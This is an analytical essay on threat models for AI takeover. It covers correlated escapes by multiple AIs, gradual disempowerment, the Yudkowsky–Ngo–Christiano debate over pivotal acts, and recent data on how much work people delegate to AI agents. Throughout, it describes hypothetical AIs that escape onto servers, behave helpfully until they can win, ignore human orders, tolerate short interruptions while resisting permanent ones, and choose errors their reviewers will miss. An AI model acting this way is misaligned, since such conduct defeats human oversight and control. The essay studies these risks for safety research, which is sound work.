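A group of AIs has a short-term correlation advantage if people would lose control when all its members sought power within a short period, even without coordinating. Carlsmith expects such an advantage to be harder still to avoid, because cutting off communication between the AIs doesn't help. But the AIs would all have to act at about the same time, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of seeking power in a given month. The probability that all ten do so is one in ten billion if the chances are independent, but 10% if all ten react in the same way to the same event.

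A war or a natural disaster could trigger takeover attempts by many AIs at once, since it might make an attempt more promising for all of them. One AI's attempt could also trigger others. Some AIs might join in because they expected a share of the gains, and others because they feared stricter controls once people caught the first AI.

Copies of one model might be especially likely to react alike. Even a thousand copies that each cared only about their own survival, and so had no common plan, might all respond to the same news by trying to escape.

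A long-term correlation advantage is the same thing over a longer period. It requires less coincidence, but Carlsmith thinks people can avoid it more easily, because they have time to deal with one attempt before the next. In his example, AI A escapes from its developer and spreads across servers in one country. AI B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that A exists.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both escape, and people need two months to find and shut down every copy of either one. If B escapes three days after A, people have to fight both for almost the whole two months, with experts and equipment that may be enough for only one. If B escapes six months after A, people have had four months to recover and repair whatever weakness let A out.

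The longer gap helps only if people can contain an escaped AI within it. If removing A took nine months, A and B would be at large together for three. For a steady series of escapes,

average number at large = escapes per month × months needed to contain each one

If an AI escapes every six months and each takes two months to contain, the average number at large at any time is one-third. With four escapes a month and the same containment time, the average is eight. In the long-term case, people lose control if they can't contain AIs as fast as they escape. An AI that nobody notices stays at large however rare escapes are. The escaped AIs might even fight each other, but that would not restore the control people had lost.

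### Would many AIs be safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many superintelligences would probably be safer for people than a world with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, so with only one AI, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. With a hundred, about ten should share humanity's values, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

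This assumes that each AI's alignment is largely independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all hundred AIs might be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs.

They use a simple model to ask whether several AIs would survive at all. The first AI needs time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second AI starts later, after a lag *L*, and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

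*A* < *L* + *D*

If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the second AI is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare its defence, it is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. If the attack takes ten days, the second AI is lost before it begins its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, partly because a hacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. On their model, the safer outcome may therefore take deliberate effort to bring about.

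### Losing control without a seizure of power

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways for people to lose control, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". Neither involves one malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage, which Christiano doesn't expect unless AI improves very fast.

The whimper scenario begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can try thousands of methods and see which ones reduce reported crime, but it is much harder to see which ones prevent crime. An AI trained to reduce reports might learn to discourage victims from complaining. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Investors may still own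 very profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has the effects they want.

The bang is a sudden failure caused by AIs that try to expand their influence. Training may favour these AIs by accident, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless until people have automated so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. At that point the AIs have less reason to behave well, and a war or a large cyberattack could start a chain of failures. In Carlsmith's terms, the AIs have a short-term correlation advantage.

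Christiano adds that this could happen without open violence. A general might give an order that the automated army ignores, and when the government tries to respond, its other systems may ignore it too. One commenter on the post says that such a world would still have robot armies, and that humanity couldn't fight back because every army worth having would be robotic. The AIs still need military force in this scenario, but people have given it to them.

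*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control that doesn't depend on any AI wanting influence. Its central idea is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. AI could remove that need in stages:

1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't.
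2. People earn a smaller share of income and make fewer business decisions, so companies have less reason to produce what people want.
3. Governments come to depend on AI for their revenue and administration. They need their citizens' work less, which gives them less reason to listen to voters.
4. AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to. It competes for their attention and influences what they want, which makes it harder for them to organise.
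5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people with less money have less influence on politics, and so less chance of passing laws that would protect their incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and could even lead to extinction if people no longer received the resources they need to live. They also argue that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not prevent this outcome. An AI might do exactly what its company asked, while competition forced the company to keep asking for things that reduced people's influence. This need not count as a takeover, because no AI has to seize power, but people would end up with as little influence as if one had seized it.

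*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes another catastrophe with no single attacker. Bales assumes that no country, company or AI dominates the world, that people can follow the pace of change, and that no AI has insatiable goals. In his scenario, harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment make each other worse until they cause a catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to examine. Such a catastrophe need not leave AI in control, but it could happen without a decisive step.

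### Could people reverse course?

If people still own the companies and elect the governments, they might change direction when things get bad. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects them to be able to do so if developers can prevent AIs from telling outrageous lies, AIs don't get strong property rights before they are fully aligned, and there is no world war. Shareholders today often know little about what their companies do, yet they receive the profits and can spend them as they like. A politician could campaign against a system that was starving the voters. The critic thinks power is more likely to end up with a few people than with no people at all.

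A co-author of the paper replied that competition can stop people from acting on what they know. A chief executive who finds a department doing harm can close it. But if every competitor has a similar department, closing one may do little except lose customers. Politicians also leave bad systems in place when their parties or rival states give them reason to. And AIs may not need legal rights if people let them make decisions in practice.

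That reply explains why a harmful system might continue better than it explains why its owners would lose influence too. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore makes a stronger case that most people could lose their influence than that everyone would. The difference may be small for an ordinary citizen, but if a dictator could still order the AIs to stop, a human would still control them.

Another objection is that truly aligned AIs would warn their users and help them organise. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argues that "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve the problem, at least in one sense of the word. A possible answer is that an AI that serves people's wishes will serve their short-sighted wishes too. Someone who wants a comfortable life this year may tell it not to discuss the next thirty years.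 Developers could make AIs that encourage people to think further ahead, but those AIs would then be steering the people they were supposed to obey.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual accounts for including only feedback that makes things worse. People also respond to what they think is happening, by organising, passing laws or refusing to use a technology. He compares this to a bank run, in which a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank because customers act on it. The expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause a major social conflict before the AI exists.

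Jedlička makes a smooth decline harder to believe, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Christiano had already allowed for popular movements and for states that "put on the brakes", and he expects those states to fall behind economically and militarily. They would fall behind much less if rival states slowed down with them.

Competition between AIs makes it harder for one AI to defeat everyone else. In accounts with no decisive step, however, it makes takeover more likely, because it gives every company and government a reason to delegate more to AIs than it would like.

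### Is there a point of no return?

In a gradual account, no AI has to take a difficult last step. AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for people to keep handing it work. People have the hardest task, since reversing the process requires them to notice what they are losing, agree to give up the benefits, and rebuild the skills and institutions they have let decline.

A takeover with no decisive step can still have a point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term "reversibility threshold" for the point after which normal institutions can't rebuild human abilities, because rebuilding would cost too much compared with leaving AI in charge.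 The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have delegated to it, and nobody knows how to locate the threshold for a real society.

People could pass this point while they are still in charge. Suppose a country would need ten years to train enough engineers to run its power grid without AI, and its government will lose effective control of the AIs in six. The AIs still obey every order, but the training had to start four years ago to finish in time. When an AI finally refuses an order, the refusal will look like the decisive step, even though the deadline for starting the training will have passed ten years earlier.

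Some gradual accounts end with a sudden event. Chin describes a loss of control in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. A healthier society might have survived the same event, so preventing that event might only postpone the catastrophe.

The point of no return would be hard to recognise. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer. He also notes that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect a subtle loss of human control until they had given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over long periods to catch the decline earlier.

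A more direct method would be to take work back from AI temporarily. A tax office could run without AI for one week each year and record what failed and how long the staff took to fix it. If the repairs took longer every year, the office would be getting closer to a point where it could no longer work without AI. The test would miss any AI that tolerated a week's interruption but would resist a permanent one.

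### What people delegate now

People are already giving AI agents more work and more freedom, most visibly in programming. Anthropic found that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with signs of AI agents at work had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent's typical uninterrupted stretch of work lasted only about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The cutoff didn't jump when new models came out, so growing trust may partly explain the increase.

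New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

In a wider sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements with access to only part of each customer's system. The share of actions that appeared to involve a person fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. If agents take on more complex work, people may supervise a smaller share of it.

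Delegation to AI has not risen steadily. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. By November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, usage had shifted back towards collaboration, which made up 52% of conversations. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers in which the use of agents had risen sharply but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone.

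Changes inside companies may be harder to undo. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. A company that has hired no beginners for ten years will have few experienced people to take the work back, even if it can cancel the software subscription in a day.

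Some evidence also suggests that people like giving up judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it. In separate data from conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and they received higher ratings than average.

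Those ratings matter because competition for customers could reward AIs that weaken people's judgement. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they don't know what caused the increase. Someone who lets an AI write their love letters can still vote, strike or switch to another product.

These trends look more like the early stages of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* than like a sudden takeover. They are only weak evidence for that scenario, because anyone who expected AI to be useful would have predicted more delegation. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more distinctive prediction that people will be unable to take the work back, and so far they usually can. The trends are also weak evidence against a single decisive act, since an AI planning one would behave helpfully until it could win.

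The two kinds of account can both be true. One author of *Gradual Disempowerment* says he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely. Once people have put AIs in charge of factories, power stations and weapons, the decisive step could be easy even for an AI that is not far more intelligent than people.

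## The argument that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act

If people could use an AI to make the world safe before any AI was able to take over, they could avoid both a sudden takeover and a gradual one. The easiest way would be a weak pivotal act, one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Nobody would then have to trust a powerful AI with unknown goals. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists, which is a large part of why he is pessimistic.

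### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spreads the argument over seven points of *AGI Ruin*. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will be able to within months or a few years.
2. Building a harmless AI doesn't stop them.
3. Stopping them takes a large act that people can't currently perform without AI.
4. An AI able to perform that act is also able to take over.
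5. The AI is therefore safe only if its developers have aligned it, and they have to succeed on the first critical try.

Few people would dispute that the existence of a harmless AI, such as a rock with a sum painted on it, doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky says people keep proposing to use AI only for some safe task, and that most of these tasks wouldn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He mocks, for example, the idea of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate.

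For the last step of the argument, Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods fall far short even of that. He compares such an AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its protective design keeps working.

### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting every GPU (graphics processing unit) in the world. Developers train and run most AI on these chips. An AI would design tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy the chips. When somebody proposes a way of making AI safe, Yudkowsky asks whether it would work on an AI that could do this. Usually, he says, either the AI in the proposal is too weak, or the proposal wouldn't keep a strong enough AI under control.

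Yudkowsky says he doesn't recommend it. Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) is a long online conversation in which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned him about why alignment is hard. In it, Yudkowsky explained that the machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world and leave everything else alone, which would take a great deal of unnecessary alignment work. He had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't describe it. He considers every sufficiently powerful act he knows of politically unacceptable, so he picked one that he could honestly disown if people were outraged.

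In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls melting the GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If it weren't an overestimate, melting the GPUs would be the least powerful act that would work, and he would have to recommend it, which he does not.

His claim is hard to check because the argument depends on how much power the smallest sufficient act takes, and he describes only an act that takes more. Readers have to take his word that the difference is mild. He adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one, and that there is no reason one should exist. The failed search is some evidence, but few people took part, and they had to guess what future AIs would be good at.

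### How soon others catch up

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had dangerous AI. After that, too many would have it for all of them to hold back. The cost of building it also falls as algorithms improve, so weaker and weaker groups could eventually do so.

If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, all of them have to be careful, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If each has an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 53% with six developers and 12% with twenty. But if the careful developers can contain the damage, their strength matters too, and a single failure need not be fatal.

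A writer who revisited the list in 2026 thought this part had aged badly. Training a leading model has become far more expensive since 2022 and depends on the cooperation of a huge number of people, so governments that took the danger seriously could stop it for much longer than two years. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves called for an international halt in their 2025 book.

One reader defended the original point by noting that Yudkowsky had already said restraint by the leaders would buy time, but would not remove the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. That defence is fair to what he wrote, but a twenty-year delay would leave much more time to find other solutions than a two-year one.

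### What people can't do without AI

Yudkowsky asks why people don't perform an act now if it doesn't require a very capable AI. Ngo offers two candidates for such an act. AI could help countries monitor every advanced AI project, so that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it could produce demonstrations and arguments frightening enough to make world leaders slow AI development.

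Yudkowsky rejected both monitoring and persuasion. He thought countries wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that AI would contribute little to it anyway. He described arguments strong enough to persuade them as superhuman manipulation, about the worst skill to try to align.

His reply on manipulation overlooks the use of evidence. An AI that had to talk a president into something with words alone might need to be dangerously persuasive. But a laboratory could also persuade the president with records of an AI escaping from its test environment, and even a fairly weak AI can supply such evidence by misbehaving. It is less clear how leaders would respond, since proof that AI is powerful might also encourage them to build it faster.

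Yudkowsky also gave Ngo a general reason to doubt any plan in which the AI only offers advice. A one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is a perfectly safe planner, but its plan is useless because Ngo could have thought of it himself. A plan that would work must have been too hard for people to find, and Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the AI's search for such a plan.

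Some tasks, though, are beyond people only because they take too long. Experts know how to look for flaws in the software that runs power stations, but there aren't enough experts to check all of it. An AI no cleverer than one of them could do the work if enough copies of it were running. So a task that people can't do this year may not require an AI that can think of things they never could.

Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of anything that somebody barely smarter than a human could do to change the situation, except build a friendly AI. Even if that is true of one such mind, it may not hold for a million. But Karnofsky used the same kind of numbers to argue that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's critics. A workforce of AIs large enough to protect the world might also be large enough to conquer it, though people would at least be able to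 understand what each AI was doing.

### Red cars and blue cars

A calculator can do sums that no person can, but it couldn't take over. So an AI that can perform an act beyond human ability may still be unable to take over. The argument holds only if the abilities needed for a pivotal act overlap with those needed for a takeover.

Yudkowsky expects an overlap mainly because skills generalise. Nobody can build an AI that is good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because both take the same skill. Developers might train an AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but then they would be relying on its motives.

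He has a second reason, which depends less on how AIs learn. Other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. An AI that could overcome all of them could also overcome much of the opposition that a takeover would meet. This argument is convincing for acts that somebody would fight, such as melting chips, but it applies much less to acts that most people would welcome, such as repairing insecure software or discovering a reliable method of alignment.

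Yudkowsky was less categorical with Ngo than he is in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that there are no weak pivotal acts. He told Ngo that if designing nanomachines were the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold, which AlphaFold 2 does without threatening anyone, a successor to AlphaFold might do it just as safely. He also thought it was possible to have an AI that built nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with a specialised skill but without the ability to learn about everything else. He didn't expect such an AI to come about by default, and he counted it among the more plausible miracles that might save humanity.

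An AI that could only design nanomachines would be narrow but not weak, because such a design is dangerous no matter who has it. Still, people would have to worry only about its products, not about the AI plotting against them.

Ngo proposed another way of keeping useful and dangerous abilities apart. An AI might do excellent experiments for a few hours but lose track of what it was doing over a week, as the early language model GPT-3 did in long texts. Such an AI could help with science but couldn't carry out a long conspiracy. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention in this way was a sensible precaution, but he didn't trust the limit to hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens, or pieces of words, could then handle about 4,000.

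A weakness that makes an AI safer is hard to preserve if it also makes the AI less useful. Customers want agents that can finish long projects, so developers have since worked hard to remove this limit. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete show their progress.

The evidence on whether skills transfer is mixed. The 2026 reviewer thought that the comparison with cars had turned out wrong in the way that matters. Companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular subjects, and models improve fastest at what they practise. If skill transferred freely, companies could train models on mathematics alone and the models would also become good at legal work.

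Critics of the review answered that training on one subject alone would soon stop working, and that each new generation of models gets better at nearly everything. One agreed that extra training could raise a model's ability in a chosen field somewhat above its general level, but not far above it. Another commentator, usually closer to the critics, admitted that training on reasoning tasks had improved other skills less than he had thought it might.

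Developers seem able to make an AI's abilities more uneven than the comparison with cars suggests. But a pivotal act would require an AI with enormous ability in one area and too little in the others to be a threat. Nobody has shown that developers can keep the gap that wide.

### Asking AI to do the alignment research

Ngo's preferred pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. He expected AIs to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power over it. Evolution shaped human brains through competition for survival and status and did little to make them good at science, but AI companies can train for science directly. Ngo thought this should make an AI with Einstein's talent for science much easier to build than one equally talented at taking over the world.

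Yudkowsky replied that using an AI to solve alignment would be more dangerous than having one design nanomachines. He hopes that humanity, if it survives at all, will do so by giving a superintelligence an engineering problem and keeping it from thinking about nearly everything else. To solve alignment, the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Those skills could help it build a successor that served its own goals and fool the people checking its work.

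His old example of uploading researchers follows the same rule, because it leaves alignment to the uploaded people. But an AI that could be trusted to build an aligned superintelligence by itself would already have to be aligned, so developers would have to solve alignment before they could give the AI that task.

Ngo suggested that an AI that answers questions might be safer than one that acts in the world. Yudkowsky didn't think the distinction helped much, because an answer has effects as soon as somebody uses it. If an AI designs a harmful molecule, it makes little difference whether the AI or a person emails the design to a laboratory.

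Ngo then imagined an AI that only made plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this could be noticeably safer, but said that if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical, it would produce plans for the real world without any change to the AI. Ngo also asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

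Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed partly about how much people can infer from human minds. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating what mathematics, science and manipulation have in common, because people can't see the connections without a deep theory of intelligence. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky accepted that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

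"Alignment research" also covers very different jobs. Inventing a new theory of how to give a superintelligence the right goals may well require the dangerous knowledge Yudkowsky describes. Reading a million conversations for signs of cheating requires much less of it, and companies already train models to do such work. Several commenters on the 2026 review objected that survival doesn't depend on these easier jobs. They said that models were still poor at the conceptual work, and that developers could improve this only by making the models better at everything.

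### Many contributions instead of one act

Christiano (2022) replied to the list two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with much of it, including that AI could take control in an abrupt coup and that aligning it on the first critical try matters. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single contribution having to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, show convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit.

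"Free energy" here means opportunities that nobody has taken. A hostile AI could get rich from a trading strategy that nobody had noticed, or break into computers through flaws that nobody had repaired. If honest AIs have already used the strategy and repaired the flaws, a newcomer of similar ability has far fewer opportunities.

Christiano also disputes the claim that the AI must go in one step from safe training to a dangerous task. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI which can't practise building nanotechnology would have to carry over its alignment, as well as its skills, from much safer tasks. Christiano expects AIs to learn skills on small tasks that give quick feedback, and expects people to combine those skills in large projects. For example, one copy of an AI might simulate a new machine, another might check the simulation for errors, and a third might suggest a better material.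 People would coordinate much of this work at first, and less over time.

The 2026 reviewer thought this was an impressively accurate description of how companies now train and use AI. Commenters were less reassured, because each small task can look harmless even if the finished machine isn't, and competition gives companies a reason to remove the people who might notice the danger.

People can also benefit from an AI's work without being able to produce it themselves, as long as they can check it. Christiano says that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with one. Readers gave him counterexamples, such as Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but a misaligned AI might choose the errors its reviewers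 were least likely to catch.

Christiano concedes that speeding up research doesn't solve the problem by itself. He writes that if people fail to solve alignment, it isn't obvious that AIs will succeed.

### What defending the world would take

Aligned AIs may have a harder job than a hostile AI, even if they are just as capable. Max Ra, a reader of Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, quotes a passage on the advantages an out-of-control AI would have over a good one. The out-of-control AI could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also wouldn't need many people to agree before acting.

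Using up free energy might not be enough. Suppose that important computer systems contain 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 900 of them. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the remaining 100, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. To reduce that to about 10%, the defenders would have to leave only two flaws unrepaired. One flaw usually won't be enough for a takeover, and good defenders would build several layers of protection, but repairing most of the flaws barely reduces the attacker's chance of finding one.

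People may also refuse to let a good AI do what defence requires. According to one reply to Christiano, they might not let it secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself without supervision. In another example from that reply, the only effective defence against hostile nanomachines is to release friendly ones, which would harm wildlife and cross every border. A government might reasonably refuse to allow this, but such concerns would not stop a hostile AI.

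Supporters of the gradual approach answer that attacks don't become easy everywhere at once. As new dangers appear, people can strengthen particular defences, and states can agree to restrict particular technologies, with AI helping to draft and enforce the agreements. Supporters also think that counting the years available is misleading, because if AIs do the thinking, two years might contain as much planning and research as several decades do now.

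That would help with research more than with politics. An AI can compare a thousand treaties overnight, but parliaments still have to ratify the one it recommends, and their members may want time to consider it.

### Which abilities come first

Both sides' arguments depend on whether AI becomes useful enough to protect the world before it becomes dangerous enough to take it over. Gradual progress alone doesn't settle this, because the abilities that threaten humanity could still develop before the ones that could save it.

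A weak pivotal act is possible only if the level of ability an AI needs to perform it, *U*, is lower than the level at which the AI could take over, *D*. Christiano's approach has no single *U*, so it depends instead on how much useful work AIs do before they reach *D*.

A rough model shows what that amount depends on. Suppose that, without AI's help, researchers would need *K* more years to build an AI that could take over. AI makes that research *k* times as fast, and makes alignment research *m* times as fast. The dangerous AI then arrives after *K* / *k* years, and by that time the world has done

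*m* × *K* / *k* years' worth of alignment research at the old pace.

With *K* set at six years, the result looks like this:

| Speed-up in building AI (*k*) | Speed-up in alignment (*m*) | Years until an AI could take over | Years' worth of alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, alignment researchers get as much done as they would have without it. This supports Christiano's point against Yudkowsky that AI improving AI needn't leave alignment behind, because AI can accelerate both. It also shows why faster progress helps only if alignment gains more from it. Work that AI can't speed up, such as persuading a government or watching how a model behaves over several years, falls behind whatever *m* is.

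Developers have some influence over the ratio because they choose which tasks to train models on and where to spend computing power. Commenters on the 2026 review disagreed about which side benefits more by default. Models learn most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of AI development. Some commenters pointed out that many safety experiments also cost little to run, so automated researchers can try far more of them. They added that published results in automated safety research were already strong. Others didn't think those experiments had much to do with aligning a superintelligence.

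Events so far have been closer to Christiano's expectations than to Yudkowsky's. According to METR, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably in 2026, but the company's July models were still too limited to pose a high risk. AI has therefore become useful for research before becoming able to take over. Yudkowsky had allowed for a period like this, but he told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if given more computing power.

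Nobody knows how much of that period remains, or whether researchers will do enough alignment research before it ends. METR's estimate covers how fast the models are improving, which is roughly *k*, but not *m*.

### The theorem-proving test

In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and that if proving theorems could save the world, he would want researchers to drop everything else and build such an AI. He added that he didn't know how to do it without killing everybody.

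Yudkowsky illustrated this with the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about how addition and multiplication are related. Suppose aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the conjecture that a computer could check. Developers could then try to build a fairly shallow AI that had memorised a vast number of patterns from other proofs and searched through combinations of them. He thought this might work without the AI ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do, but he didn't know of any theorem whose proof would have such an effect in real life.

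A test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

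Mathematicians had failed to prove the theorem for 167 years, but the AI's proof didn't change the strategic situation. Companies kept training and selling models, and no developer became less able to build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky had correctly listed the theorem on Arbital among the achievements that wouldn't be pivotal.

The proof also supports Ngo's side, because it shows that people can get superhuman work out of an AI in a deep subject without a catastrophe, which Yudkowsky had said he didn't know how to do. But they could use the result without trusting Claude, because a computer could check every line. No program can similarly check whether a proposed alignment method will keep a superintelligence loyal. Yudkowsky objected for similar reasons when Ngo compared alignment with theorem-proving. He said that people have to judge scientific work themselves, and that a scientist also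 has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments in it.

Claude is also a general-purpose model. Ngo and Yudkowsky had been discussing an AI trained on mathematics and perhaps nothing else, which might be safe because it knew little about people or computers. Claude writes software and talks to millions of people, and Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so this work wasn't safe because Claude knew only mathematics.

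Yudkowsky can take this as support for his comparison with cars, since the system that reached superhuman mathematics can also do many other things. Ngo can reply that its abilities are still uneven. METR found earlier in the year that Claude Mythos 5, despite its skill, was poor at deciding what mattered in an open-ended project.

As Christiano hopes, a general model could also help with alignment in ways that a pure theorem-prover couldn't, such as reading research, proposing experiments and writing the code to run them. Its developers can use the same skills to build the next model.

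## Whether anyone should plan a pivotal act

Even if a company built an AI that could safely perform a pivotal act, people could still object to one organisation forcing such a change on everyone else. Some critics think that merely planning a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous, and that governments and companies could bring about the same change together.

### The effects of intending one

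The best-known case against such plans is *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, by the AI researcher Critch (2022). He considers an organisation that intends to use a safe AI to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force. The AI could do this without hurting anybody, by deleting competitors' data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, running media campaigns against them, or threatening to do any of this unless they stopped.

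Such an organisation has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust outsiders, who will then be reluctant to work with them. As the organisation grows, its members will start to suspect each other, because a new colleague with conventional opinions might betray the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, which makes a rash decision more likely.

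The intention to carry out a pivotal act also affects rivals, who will hear about it when employees change jobs. A rival that expects an attack has a reason to build its own powerful AI first and to take more risks along the way. Its managers may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong.

Critch is predicting how people would behave, and he gives no example of a company that tried this. In 2022 he noted with relief that none of the leading AI companies seemed to have adopted such a plan. But the harm he describes doesn't require a real plan, because suspicion of one would be enough to frighten a rival.

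He agrees that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first company with a safe AI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. Long before it could do that, he argues, the company will probably have developed surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who will help to regulate AI.

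Critch even supports developing weapons that destroy computer hardware, for emergencies such as an AI escaping onto the internet. An example would be a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse device. He objects only to AI companies building them.

A commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour a pivotal act have usually considered governments and concluded that they won't act in time. Yudkowsky said that Critch's emergency weapons sounded obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to try something much simpler first, such as getting a ban on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. He promised to change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch could get the weapons built.

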